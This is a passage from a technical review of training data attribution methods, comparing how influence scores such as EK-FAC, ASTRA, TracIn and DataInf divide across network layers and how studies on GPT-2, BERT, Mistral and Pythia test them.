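Large networks don't allow a full inversion, but an iterative method can approach the same answer. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, introduced a method called ASTRA that starts from the EK-FAC result and corrects it. The aim is to find the vector $x=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}q$, where $G$ is the full Gauss-Newton matrix and $q$ is the query gradient. Each step is

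$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[q-(G+\lambda I)\,x_k\big]$$

where $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC matrix and $\alpha$ is a step size. The bracket is the amount by which the current $x$ fails to solve the problem, and EK-FAC's inverse turns that shortfall into a correction. The method never stores $G$. It only multiplies vectors by estimates of $G$ from small random batches of data, and these products include the curvature between layers.

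If the iteration starts from zero with $\alpha=1$, its first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. In the earlier two-layer example, where the true score is 1/3 and the block-diagonal score is 1/2, the first four steps give 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125. Wang and colleagues needed 200 or 300 steps with EK-FAC, whereas the same iteration without it can take thousands on a real network.

The ASTRA experiments covered seven settings, including GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, where computing the LDS took 1,000 retrained models. ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost all of the settings and reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many. Averaging the scores from models trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was for a convolutional image classifier, where the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging.

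These gains can't be credited to the links between layers alone, because ASTRA also corrects EK-FAC's errors within each layer and any error from estimating the curvature with only one sampled label per input. For convolutional layers, EK-FAC makes two further assumptions about how gradients vary across an image, which probably explains part of the largest gain. Running the same iteration with the blocks between layers set to zero, and comparing the result with the full one, would show how much the links contribute.

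ASTRA could also provide a better layer split with little extra computation. Once the iteration has produced $x$, multiplying each layer's part of it by the same layer's part of a training gradient gives terms that add up to the full score. These terms split the score by the layer where the training gradient enters, and they include the curvature between layers. Comparing them with the EK-FAC terms for the same texts would directly test whether a middle-layer peak remains. Wang and colleagues evaluated total scores, and for GPT-2 they used only the MLP layers, as Grosse and colleagues had done.

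Another of their experiments explains why stopping an iterative method early can distort a layer profile. They sorted directions in weight space by curvature and recomputed the scores with only the high-curvature ones. On two sets of small images, the LDS fell markedly, so the low-curvature directions were important for attribution. Without EK-FAC, the basic iteration converges last in these directions, so stopping it after $J$ steps has roughly the effect of adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping.

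In the toy network with curvature 10 for weight A and 0.1 for weight B, ten steps with $\alpha=0.09$ bring A's term to its final value of 0.1, but B's term reaches only 0.86 when its final value is 10. B's share is then 90% instead of 99%, and the total is less than a tenth of its final value. If one layer of a real network has much lower curvature than the others, stopping early shrinks its share in the same way. The cut-off in *Better Hessians Matter* also removes low-curvature directions, which is another reason to repeat that experiment with different cut-offs.

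### Single layers compared with the whole network

Two older studies tested a cruder simplification. They examined how unevenly the raw gradients are spread and how well one layer can represent the rest, without correcting for curvature between layers.

Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, compared scores from single layers with scores from the whole network. The models were GPT-2 and BART, two language models from 2019, and the scores were plain products of gradients with no curvature matrix. For GPT-2, Schioppa took 4,096 pairs of texts and calculated the correlation between each layer's score and the full score:

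| Part of GPT-2 | Correlation with the full score |
| --- | --- |
| Token embeddings | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.75 |
| Layer 2 | 0.89 |
| Layer 3 | 0.90 |
| Layer 4 | 0.89 |
| Layer 5 | 0.78 |
| Layer 6 | 0.38 |

In BART, which has separate stacks of layers for processing input and generating output, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. Schioppa concluded that researchers should stop selecting only some layers to save memory. Compressing the whole gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection gave a correlation of 0.98 for GPT-2, higher than that of any single layer.

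In the GPT-2 figures, some correlation between each layer's score and the total is automatic because the total includes that score, so the figures don't necessarily add evidence that middle layers are special. If the seven parts varied independently and by equal amounts, each would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt7$, or 0.38, with their sum. A layer with 81% of the variance would reach 0.90 even if it were unrelated to all the others. A high correlation can therefore mean that a layer's scores vary with those of the rest of the network or merely that its gradients are large. Raw gradient products depend on the scale of each layer's weights, so large gradients needn't reflect anything about the function the model computes.

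The Hessian gave a similar result. Schioppa estimated the ten largest eigenvalues of the full matrix from those of each layer's own block, allowing for a rescaling and a shift. The error was at least 19% for every part of GPT-2. This is some evidence that a single layer's block poorly predicts the curvature of the whole network. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of omitting links between layers from ordinary differences between layers. The study also didn't compare any of its influence scores with retraining, so a layer with a low correlation might still rank training data usefully.

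Two years earlier, in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found that gradients can be extremely uneven across layers. They studied backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds training images with a hidden trigger so that the model later mislabels any image containing it. In a nine-layer image classifier, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length on the attacked images, on average over training. Which of the two layers dominated depended on the trigger.

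A plain gradient product for such a network mostly reflects those two layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd were concerned that it would miss important weights in other layers, so they divided each layer's part of the gradient by its length before multiplying. They called this layerwise renormalisation. Each layer's term becomes a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1 whatever the size of the layer's gradients.

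Suppose the two gradients each have length 10 in layer A, with a cosine of 0.1, and length 1 in layer B, with a cosine of 0.9. The raw terms are 10 and 0.9, so layer A contributes 92% of the score. After renormalisation the terms are 0.1 and 0.9, and layer A contributes 10%. The method resembles a curvature correction that uses one number per layer instead of a matrix, but the number comes from the two examples rather than the whole training set.

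Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the effect on ranking by removing the highest-scoring training images and retraining. They started from networks trained on eight classes of image, fine-tuned them to tell apart the other two, and chose test images that the networks sometimes got wrong. Removing the top images from a better ranking should cause more errors on the chosen test image. Layerwise renormalisation performed best in almost every case, but scaling the whole gradient to unit length did slightly better when they removed a large part of the training set.

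This result supports giving more weight to layers with small gradients when the aim is to rank images. It doesn't show that the renormalised shares are correct. The weights in a layer with tiny gradients barely change during a step of plain gradient descent, however well the two gradients agree there, so a split meant to locate the weights that changed should give that layer a small share.

### Which parts of a score the tests check

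Grosse and colleagues tested their method on small networks by comparing EK-FAC scores with the PBRF, the response that damped Gauss-Newton scores are meant to estimate. The EK-FAC scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as scores from a slow iterative solver did, and better than plain gradient products did. This supports using the total scores to estimate the PBRF, at least for networks small enough to test.

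Sindlinger and colleagues provided a different check, using language models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They filtered out the sentences containing a given grammatical pattern or fact, then retrained to confirm that the model had learned from those sentences. For the rules governing words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A good influence method should therefore rank such sentences highly.

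The researchers compared three methods: GradSim, which uses no curvature; TrackStar, which uses a block-diagonal matrix calculated from compressed gradients; and K-FAC. To isolate the pattern being studied, they ranked each training sentence by how much more it influenced a correct sentence than an incorrect one that differed only in that pattern.

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar was best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the pattern, compared with at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. A simple word-matching method found the reflexive sentences perfectly.

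Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee has no reflexive pronoun, but it might help a model choose "himself" in "the boy hurt himself". The retrieval figures therefore understate how often the methods found useful data. The researchers trained only small models, each with one seed, so the ranking of methods could change at a larger scale.

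None of the three methods includes curvature between layers, which is the main limitation for splitting influence by layer. K-FAC's advantage over GradSim shows that correcting for curvature within layers is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether curvature between layers matters. The comparison also doesn't identify one method whose layer shares deserve the most trust, since the best method for facts was not the best for grammar.

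More generally, tests of totals can't validate a split because different splits can have the same totals. Adding 5 to each score's lower-layer term and subtracting 5 from its upper-layer term leaves the totals unchanged, along with their LDS, their correlation with the PBRF and the ranking of sentences, but the layer profile can change completely. In practice, a method might estimate totals well because it overstates one layer's term and understates another's.

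The LDS doesn't even test whether the total is the right size, because it uses only the order of the predictions. If interchangeable layers made all the scores several times too large, the LDS could still be 1. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the LDS either, because all the halves of the training set contain the same number of examples. The LDS also depends on the summed scores of half the training set, whereas Grosse and colleagues' profiles describe only the highest-scoring texts.

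A check on the split needs a measurement from each layer. One option is to compute the PBRF itself, which gives how each layer's parameters actually change when a training example is slightly reweighted. Multiplying each layer's change by that layer's part of the gradient of the query's log-probability gives the split by movement, including the effect of curvature between layers. Researchers could then compare this split with the EK-FAC terms for the same example.

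Repeating the comparison over several training seeds would show how stable a profile is. Wang and colleagues improved their total scores by averaging over seeds, so the score from a single network partly reflects random variation in its training. Layer terms may vary even more, because differences between seeds can cancel when the terms are added. Grosse and colleagues profiled one trained model of each size, so some of the difference they found between the largest and smallest models could also appear between two models of the same size.

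## Layer-restricted scores tested on practical tasks

Researchers can test a layer-restricted score without knowing how the total score should be divided among layers. They rank training examples by one layer's score, remove or reweight the examples at the top or bottom, retrain the model and measure how it changes. Repeating this for each layer shows which one gives the most useful ranking. That layer is not necessarily where the examples had their effect. In two of these studies, some of the most useful scores came from weights that never changed during training.

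### The argument against the last layer

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued against the common practice of computing scores from the last layer alone, because different examples' effects on late layers cancel out. Suppose one example pushes a weight up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1. The weight stays where it is, so it contributes nothing to what the model learned, but both examples still have large gradients there, which inflate their scores. Yeh and colleagues measured this with a cancellation ratio:

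$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c\sum_i \eta_c\,\lVert\nabla_W L(z_i,\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}$$

The numerator sums the sizes of the steps that each training example $z_i$ would cause by itself at each checkpoint $c$. The denominator is the distance the weights $W$ moved between checkpoints.

One test of the idea used a small convolutional network that sorts news stories into four topics. Apart from its word embeddings, the network had 21,222 weights. Of these, 102 were biases, constants added to a unit's output regardless of the input. The biases' summed gradients were 12% larger than those of the other weights, but the biases changed only about a sixth as much.

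To see whether this mattered, the researchers deleted the training examples scored as most helpful for a test text and retrained the network, which should lower its prediction for the correct topic. Deleting the examples scored as most harmful should raise it. Leaving the biases out of the TracIn score (the gradient product without a curvature matrix) increased the fall from 0.036 to 0.065 and the rise from 0.011 to 0.046.

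They then compared scores from single layers, with the biases left out:

| Weights used | Cancellation ratio | Change after deleting helpful examples | Change after deleting harmful examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First layer (embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

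The two layers with less cancellation gave better scores, although four layers are too few to establish a trend. Yeh and colleagues suggest that late layers contain logic that many examples share. Consistent with this, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last.

### Scores from word embeddings

Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed computing TracIn from the word embeddings alone. A text's gradient is zero for the embedding of any word that it doesn't contain, so the score reduces to a sum over the words that both texts share:

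$$\sum_{w\,\in\, z_m\cap z_q}\nabla_w L(z_m)\cdot\nabla_w L(z_q)$$

Here $\nabla_w$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of word $w$. Each gradient has passed back through every layer above, so the score depends on how the model interprets the word in context, as well as on whether both examples contain it. The researchers showed this with the word "not" in a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The gradient product for "not" was 0.34 between examples containing "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read". It was only −0.05 between the first example and one containing "She not only started playing the piano", where "not" doesn't negate anything.

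The tests used BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers fine-tuned as classifiers. The table shows the average change in the prediction for the correct class after deleting the most helpful examples, so a more negative number is better. The word-matching score multiplies a standard measure of word overlap by the similarity of the two texts' error signals at the output.

| Task and model | Last layer | Word matching | Embeddings |
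| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 |
| Sentence inference, BERT | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.030 |

Deleting the most harmful examples gave a similar pattern. Part of the embeddings' advantage probably comes from shared words, because word matching also beat the last layer on toxic comments and news topics with BERT. But word matching failed on sentence inference, where a single negation can reverse the answer, while the embedding score had its largest effect on that task.

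The last-layer score may also have done poorly because it largely picked out training examples that the model predicted badly, whatever the test comment said. It ranked one training comment among the 20 most helpful or 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments. On average, 49 of its top 100 examples were also in the top 100 by size of error signal alone, while 22 were in the top 100 by similarity of activations.

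The last layer contributed little in a further experiment. The researchers took 40 comments that BERT had misclassified by a modest margin and tried to correct each one by deleting 50 harmful training examples and retraining. This worked 73% of the time with the embedding score and 33% of the time with an influence function on the last layer, compared with 30% for retraining without deleting anything.

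These results support the paper's title, but they don't show that the first layer is the best one, because the researchers compared the embeddings in BERT and RoBERTa only with the last layer. They tested intermediate layers only in the small convolutional network. They also caution that their analysis of cancellation may not apply to models that generate text.

### Removing mislabelled examples

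*First is Not Really Better Than Last* reports a broader comparison that includes the middle layers. The researchers used eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review or whether two questions mean the same thing. They took up to 4,500 training examples from each dataset and flipped 20% of the labels at random. They fine-tuned four models, training only a classification head and small matrices (LoRA modules) added to the attention part of every layer.

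Next they divided each model into word embeddings, four equal groups of layers and the classification head. For each part, they scored the training examples by their influence on 500 validation examples, removed the 30% with the worst scores, and fine-tuned the model again from the start. They repeated everything with 10 random seeds. If a score is useful, filtering by it should remove most of the examples with flipped labels and so raise accuracy on a separate test set.

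The experiments used three scores: TracIn, a cosine version of it, and DataInf, which approximates the inverse curvature matrix with little computation. The table shows which part of each model did best under each score. The number in brackets is the share of comparisons with other parts of the same model in which that part did better.

| Model | DataInf | TracIn | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
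| RoBERTa-Large, 24 layers | Top quarter (0.55) | Embeddings (0.54) | Third quarter (0.56) |
| Llama-3.2 1B, 16 layers | Second quarter (0.58) | Lower half (0.54) | Lower half (0.53) |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 28 layers | Lowest and third quarters (0.49) | Second quarter (0.57) | Third quarter (0.61) |
| Mistral 7B, 32 layers | Second quarter (0.60) | Lowest quarter (0.61) | Lowest quarter (0.60) |

The researchers ran DataInf only on the layers and the head, because it required too much computation for the embeddings. Early and middle layers did best on Qwen and Mistral, while the best part of RoBERTa depended heavily on which score was used. The only consistent result was that the classification head did badly, which agrees with Yeh and colleagues.

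On Mistral, the researchers put the gap between the best and worst layers at 10 to 15%, but it varied a great deal between tasks. With DataInf, filtering by the second quarter of the layers gave 82% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 65% for the head. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the averages for all five parts were within about 1 percentage point of each other.

Removing 30% of the examples at random is the baseline. For Mistral on film reviews, random removal gave 81%, nearly as good as using scores from the second quarter of the layers and far better than using scores from the head. On CoLA it gave 78%, better than any of the DataInf scores. For Llama, no group of layers clearly beat random removal over the eight datasets. Llama's scores ranked many flipped examples among the most harmful, but also ranked many among the most helpful.

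The researchers later tried Llama's most promising matrices, the LoRA modules for the attention values in two middle layers. With these, three of the combinations had a better average rank than random removal, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. In the other models too, one type of LoRA matrix on the attention values usually found the most flipped labels. The result can therefore depend on the matrix chosen within a layer as well as on the layer.

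In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral on text-generation tasks, such as mathematics problems, and checked whether the highest-scoring training examples belonged to the same category as the test example. Early layers were consistently weak, and performance generally peaked around layers 20 to 24. This supports the claim that the first layers aren't always the best. But Mistral's lowest quarter of layers had been among its best for finding flipped labels in the earlier test, so a layer's usefulness also depends on the task.

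The experiment can't show how curvature between layers affects these rankings because the scores leave it out. The paper presents the Hessian for the usual classification loss as block-diagonal, with one block per layer, but this is an approximation, not a property of the loss.

### Cancellation as a predictor

The same experiments test the cancellation argument. If cancellation makes a layer's scores worse, filtering with scores from parts of the model with high cancellation ratios should give lower accuracy. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* reports rank correlations between cancellation and accuracy that stayed between −0.3 and 0.3 for every part of RoBERTa, Llama and Mistral, and most were close to zero.

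The mismatch is clearest in Llama. Its average cancellation ratio was 8.4 in the lowest quarter of the layers, fell steadily with depth to 4.0 in the top quarter, and was 3.1 in the classification head. The argument implies that layers with higher ratios should give worse scores, but the lower half of the layers gave the best scores and the head gave the worst. The embeddings did have the lowest ratio in every model, as Yeh and colleagues had found. Unlike their study, the later one measured cancellation at a single checkpoint rather than over the whole of training.

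The paper also has a theorem showing that a weight with near-total cancellation can improve a score. Consider one mislabelled and one clean training example, and two weights, A and B:

| | Gradient for A | Gradient for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabelled example | 1 | 1 |
| Clean example | −0.5 | −1 |
| Validation example | 1 | 1 |

The gradients for B cancel completely, so its ratio is infinite, while A's is 3. Using A alone, the two training examples have TracIn scores of 1 and −0.5, a gap of 1.5. Adding B changes the scores to 2 and −1.5, which widens the gap to 3.5. B helps because the wrong and right labels pull it in opposite directions, which is also why its gradients cancel.

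The theorem is that adding the high-cancellation weight widens the gap for at least one validation example. Its proof relies on the two weights' gradients agreeing in sign for at least one validation example, which is plausible but not guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that the gap can shrink for other validation examples. If the validation gradient for B were −1, for instance, adding B would reduce the gap from 1.5 to 0.5. The theorem refutes the rule that high-cancellation weights always harm a score, but it doesn't show that including them usually helps.

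### Averages and votes

The head's poor results depended on how the researchers combined scores over the validation set. They usually averaged each training example's scores over all 500 validation examples. A few validation examples with very large gradients can dominate this average, and large positive and negative scores can cancel out.

The researchers also tried voting. For each validation example, the training example with the worst score got $k$ votes, the next worst got $k-1$, and so on down to zero. They then removed the training examples with the most votes. On Qwen, TracIn and DataInf found the most flipped labels when $k$ was between 10 and 50. At these values, each validation example gave votes to only a small fraction of the training examples.

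Switching from averages to votes raised TracIn scores for Mistral's classification head from rank 12 to rank 1 among all combinations of method and layer. Accuracy after filtering rose from 74% to 90% on film reviews and from 71% to 84% on QNLI, a question-answering task. Eleven combinations tied for first place, all of them using votes, and they covered every part of the model from the embeddings to the head.

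Voting also left out validation examples that the model got wrong, but this doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Adding up ranks over the same correctly predicted examples moved the head only to rank 9. Most of the gain probably came from counting only the worst-scoring training examples each time.

The gradients were the same in each case, so Mistral's head already contained enough information to find many of the flipped labels, but averaging hid it. Voting isn't always better, though. With cosine scores from the second quarter of Mistral's layers, it reduced accuracy on film reviews from 89% to 76%.

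A layer's share of the total influence score may not show how useful that layer is for finding flipped labels. On Mistral, averaged TracIn scores from all layers together gave accuracy within about 1 percentage point of those from the head alone on each of the eight datasets. This suggests that the head's large gradients dominated the sum. If so, the part of the model with the largest share of the total score was also one of the worst at finding flipped labels.

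### Layer totals as a guide to model design

Askari and colleagues tested their layer totals, the sums of positive influence in each layer, by using them to divide a limited budget among layers.

In their first application, the researchers divided a budget of experts among the layers. Each layer has several of these small LoRA modules, and a trained router chooses a few for each token. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five tasks with their allocation and with four alternatives: the same number of experts in every layer, two fixed patterns that favour one end of the network, and AlphaLoRA, which uses statistics of the trained weights.

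| Allocation of experts | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| More in the upper layers | 74.8% |
| Equal | 80.5% |
| AlphaLoRA | 80.5% |
| More in the lower layers | 81.0% |
| Influence, positive scores | 81.8% |
| Influence, all scores | 81.9% |
| Influence, top 25% of examples | 82.3% |

The best influence-based allocation beat the best alternative by 1.3 percentage points, but its advantage wasn't consistent across tasks. Equal allocation did best on grammatical acceptability, and AlphaLoRA did best on a test of common sense. A fixed pattern that favoured lower layers came close without using any training data, so part of the benefit may come from favouring those layers in general.

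The second application was pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. The researchers removed half of Mistral's weights and used the layer totals to decide how many to remove from each layer. They report a 0.90% improvement over AlphaPruning, which also varies the amount by layer. But removing the same fraction from every layer was a stronger baseline. With SparseGPT, the best of the three pruning methods they tried, average accuracy was 60.61% for the influence-based allocation, 60.45% for equal pruning and 60.07% for AlphaPruning. The researchers had also smoothed the totals across neighbouring layers, so the result is weak evidence about individual layers.

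The researchers' most relevant finding for locating influence is that two common scores could rank nearly opposite layers highest for the same model and data. The main experiments used DataInf to allocate experts. When the researchers recalculated the allocations with TracIn, the rank correlation between the two allocations was 0.44 on one task, between −0.22 and 0.12 on three others, and −0.69 on the last.

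Askari and colleagues conclude that methods without curvature fail to capture how well each layer is trained, but the disagreement between TracIn and DataInf doesn't by itself show which method is wrong. TracIn's layer totals depend on the scale of each layer's weights, which is a good reason to distrust them, but DataInf's totals could also be inaccurate. Fine-tuning with TracIn's allocations would show whether they are less useful than DataInf's.

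### Error signals from the last layer

Yang and colleagues' simplified score uses only the last layer's error signals. Its correlation with Shapley values varied less across checkpoints than that of the ordinary gradient product, with a standard deviation of 0.02 compared with 0.15. The ordinary score's correlation fell to almost −0.2 at one point in training.

They attribute this to noise that accumulates in error signals as they pass back through the network. If this explanation is right, the ordinary score's terms for lower layers will be noisier than those for upper layers, and a layer profile from a single checkpoint could be unreliable even if the total is accurate.

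The researchers also used their score to choose data during training, removing from each batch any example with negative estimated influence on a validation set. When they continued the pretraining of GPT-Neo, the method skipped only 135 examples and made no practical difference. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text, was 8.08669 with or without it.

The effect was larger in fine-tuning. On four classification tasks, the method skipped 49% to 67% of the examples in each epoch, and accuracy was 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points higher than with training on every example. This comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from choosing good examples or from training on fewer. Even if the choice of examples was responsible, they were chosen using a score that doesn't measure how the error signals differ between layers.

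### Weighting examples separately at each layer

A more recent method assumes that different examples matter at different layers. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, without changing its weights. One approach collects activations from texts that express a concept and from neutral texts, then fits a map at each layer that moves the neutral activations towards the concept's. Existing versions weight all texts equally, including those that express the concept poorly.

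*Steering by Influence* (October 2026) describes a version that weights the concept texts by influence. It defines the concept with prompts that each have two endings. One prompt stops at "saw an elegant tall" and continues with either "striding giraffe", which contains the concept, or "soaring cloud", which doesn't. The query gradient averages the gradients from many such prompts, each scaled to the same length so that none dominates. EK-FAC then gives each concept text a separate term for each layer's MLP weights, as in Grosse and colleagues' work.

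The method turns these terms into weights in two steps:

1. Within each layer, subtract the mean of the terms and divide by their standard deviation.
2. Apply a softmax, with an adjustable temperature that can make the weights nearly equal or concentrate them on one text.

The first step removes differences in scale between layers, so the weights for a layer that accounts for 1% of the total influence vary as much as those for a layer that accounts for 50%. The method therefore uses the order and spacing of the texts within each layer, but not each layer's share of the total influence. This avoids some of the problems with those shares, such as their dependence on damping.

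The researchers tested the method on reducing toxic language, making a model mention particular objects and making its answers more truthful. They report better steering than existing methods that fit the same kind of map with equal weights, with little loss of general ability. This is some evidence that influence scores can identify good examples of a concept. The comparison doesn't test whether the weights need to differ between layers, because one set of weights based on each text's total score might work equally well. Comparing layer-specific weights with total-score weights at the same temperature would isolate the value of the split. Another control would be to shuffle the weights between layers, so that layer 5 used layer 20's, for example.

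The method also assumes that a text with a large influence term for layer 20 produces activations there that represent the concept well. This assumption may be wrong, because the term also depends on how closely the text's error signals match the query's.

### Useful scores from frozen weights

The word embeddings provide the best evidence that a layer can be useful for scoring training examples even if those examples didn't change it. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* froze the embeddings during fine-tuning and computed their gradients only to score the examples, so no flipped label could have changed them. Yet the embeddings gave the best scores of any part of RoBERTa under TracIn, and did nearly as well as the best layers on Mistral under the cosine score.

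Yeh and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether their score depended on shared words. They considered only the 5,000 of 50,000 training comments that overlapped least with the test comment. In normal training, deleting the examples chosen by any of the scores failed to move the prediction in the expected direction. With frozen embeddings, the influence between such comments was strong enough to detect, and the embedding score found the influential ones better than last-layer scores did. Much of its success came from words and markers that appear in nearly every text, such as the start and end tokens, and it stopped working when the researchers excluded these.

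Frozen weights can give useful scores because a gradient describes how the loss would respond if the weights changed, even if training never changes them. An embedding's gradient depends on every layer above it. If two texts have similar embedding gradients, the whole network processes them similarly, so training on one is likely to affect the other through the weights that training does update.

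Retraining tests check this kind of prediction. The researchers remove some examples, retrain every part of the model that isn't frozen, and measure the combined result. A layer scores well if its gradients predict that result, even if its own weights contribute little or nothing to it. Conversely, a layer can score badly although training changed it substantially. Mistral's classification head ranked near the bottom or joint first depending on whether the researchers averaged the scores or counted votes, although the flipped labels had the same effect on its weights in both cases. Finding where the flipped labels acted would require an experiment in which only chosen parts of the model could learn from them.

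## Retraining experiments on chosen heads and layers

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence scores to find the training data that shaped a single attention head. They then changed that data and retrained the model to see how the head developed. Other researchers have kept the data fixed and let only some of the weights learn from it. This tests more directly where in the model a document has its effect.

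### Influence scores for one attention head

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If token B follows token A in a text and A appears again later, the head raises the probability of B. It can rely on a previous-token head in a lower layer, which attends from each position to the token just before it, so that B's position also contains the information that A came just before it.

Chen and colleagues made two changes to the influence formula. They used only the head's own weights, and they replaced the query's log-probability with a probe, a number that measures how well the head does its job:

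$$\mathcal{I}_h(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f_h^\top\, \hat H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

Here $\theta_h$ denotes the head's weights, $f_h$ is the probe, and $\hat H_h$ is the EK-FAC curvature of those weights. A positive score means that giving the text $z$ more weight during training should strengthen the head.

For previous-token heads, the probe is the average attention to the preceding token in random sequences. The score covers the head's query and key matrices, which determine where it attends. For induction heads, the model reads sequences in which random blocks of tokens repeat, and the probe adds up how much the head's output directly favours the tokens it should copy. This score covers the query and key matrices as well as the value and output matrices, which determine what information the head moves.

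The researchers treated the query and key matrices as one block because attention depends on their product. They ignored the curvature linking this block to the other two matrices, which they argued was negligible. The induction score is therefore a sum of three terms within a single head, and it relies on the same kind of approximation as splitting scores by layer.

### Deleting and repeating the top-ranked data

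Chen and colleagues trained four models from the open Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. They scored every training sample from the short period in which each head formed. For the induction head in the smallest model, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which contained 1,024,000 samples. They then repeated the training, either masking the gradients of the top-ranked samples so that the model learned nothing from them, or inserting extra copies of those samples. Most runs changed about a tenth of the samples scored. In control runs, they masked or repeated randomly chosen samples.

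Masking the top-ranked samples delayed or weakened the head, and repeating them made it form sooner. The random changes had little effect. These results held for both types of head and all four model sizes.

The highest-ranked samples for induction heads were full of repetition. They included XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, source code, database rows and meaningless text such as "Aczg" repeated many times. In the smallest model, the top 10% of samples contributed up to half of the total positive influence.

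But the runs with masked and repeated samples eventually reached similar head scores. The head also made some progress when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples in the period. The influential samples therefore affected how fast the head formed more than whether it formed, so a test at the end of training could miss their effect. This fits Grosse and colleagues' expectation that scores from a finished model will miss the formation of circuits, and it shows that scores computed while a circuit is forming can detect some of it.

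The researchers also used a language model to turn the top 2,000 samples from the smallest model into templates for synthetic text. Inserting this text raised the induction head's score at the end of the training period by 10% to 16%, depending on model size. In the 160-million-weight model, templates from the model's own top samples raised the score by 3%, while templates from the smallest model's samples raised it by about 10%.

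Masking and repeating the samples also changed in-context learning, which Chen and colleagues measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the first 50. They take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But masking a sample removes its gradient from every weight in the model, so other components that learn from repetitive text could also be responsible. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

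### Whether restricting the weights matters

The same problem limits what the experiment can show about location. The results are good evidence that the ranking finds data that matter for the head, but the data may have acted partly through other weights, such as those of the previous-token head below it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out these indirect effects. Masking the samples' gradients only in the induction head would show how much of the effect goes through the head's own weights.

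It is also unclear whether restricting the score to one head improves the ranking. The probe measures copying in repeated sequences, so repetitive text might rank highly whichever weights the score includes. The obvious baseline is a score with the same probe and all of the model's weights. The paper's appendix on robustness has no such baseline, but it reports four other checks:

- The top-ranked samples were largely the same across random seeds.
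- Control samples with the same repeated word sequences, and with similar entropy and subject area, sped up the head less than the top-ranked samples did.
- A probe that measured only the head's attention pattern gave a less effective ranking.
- Removing the head from the trained model reduced the score of the correct token by an amount that rose and fell with the head's attention score over training.

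The attention-only probe comes closest to the missing baseline, but it doesn't separate the two changes to the formula. A head's attention pattern doesn't depend on its own value and output matrices, so their gradients are zero under this probe. Changing the probe therefore also changed which weights contributed to the score.

Comparisons between heads have a similar problem. In the smallest model, the top three induction heads shared many influential samples with each other but far fewer with three other heads. The top 100,000 samples for one induction head also had scores about ten times lower for most heads that don't do induction. But each head's score used its own weights and measured its own behaviour, so either the weights or the behaviour could explain these differences.

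The overlap among induction heads and the success of the smallest model's templates in larger models both suggest that the exact choice of weights matters little as long as the probe measures copying. If whole-model scores picked the same samples, restricting the score to one head would still save computation, but the ranking would contain no information about where the samples acted.

Changing the training data can also move a behaviour from one head to another. In the 160-million-weight model, it weakened some induction heads and strengthened others, and one head's score fell by 0.26. In the smallest model, the largest change was about 0.1, and most heads changed in the same direction. Measuring a single head in a larger model could therefore make a behaviour seem to disappear when it has only moved.

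Chen and colleagues also scored data for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain them because of the cost. The top samples included tables of monthly figures, lists of similar search phrases and fragments of web code. The researchers saw more abstract repetition in these than in the smallest Pythia model's samples. That judgement comes from reading a few examples, as does much of the evidence that middle layers carry themes.

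### Freezing layers while a model learns new facts

Restricting which layers can learn is an established technique in fine-tuning. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that training only some layers could match or beat the usual approaches when new data differed from the original training data. The best layers to train depended on how the data differed, and for corrupted images they were the first few. This result shows which layers can produce a useful change, but the change may occur in different layers when all of them are free to learn.

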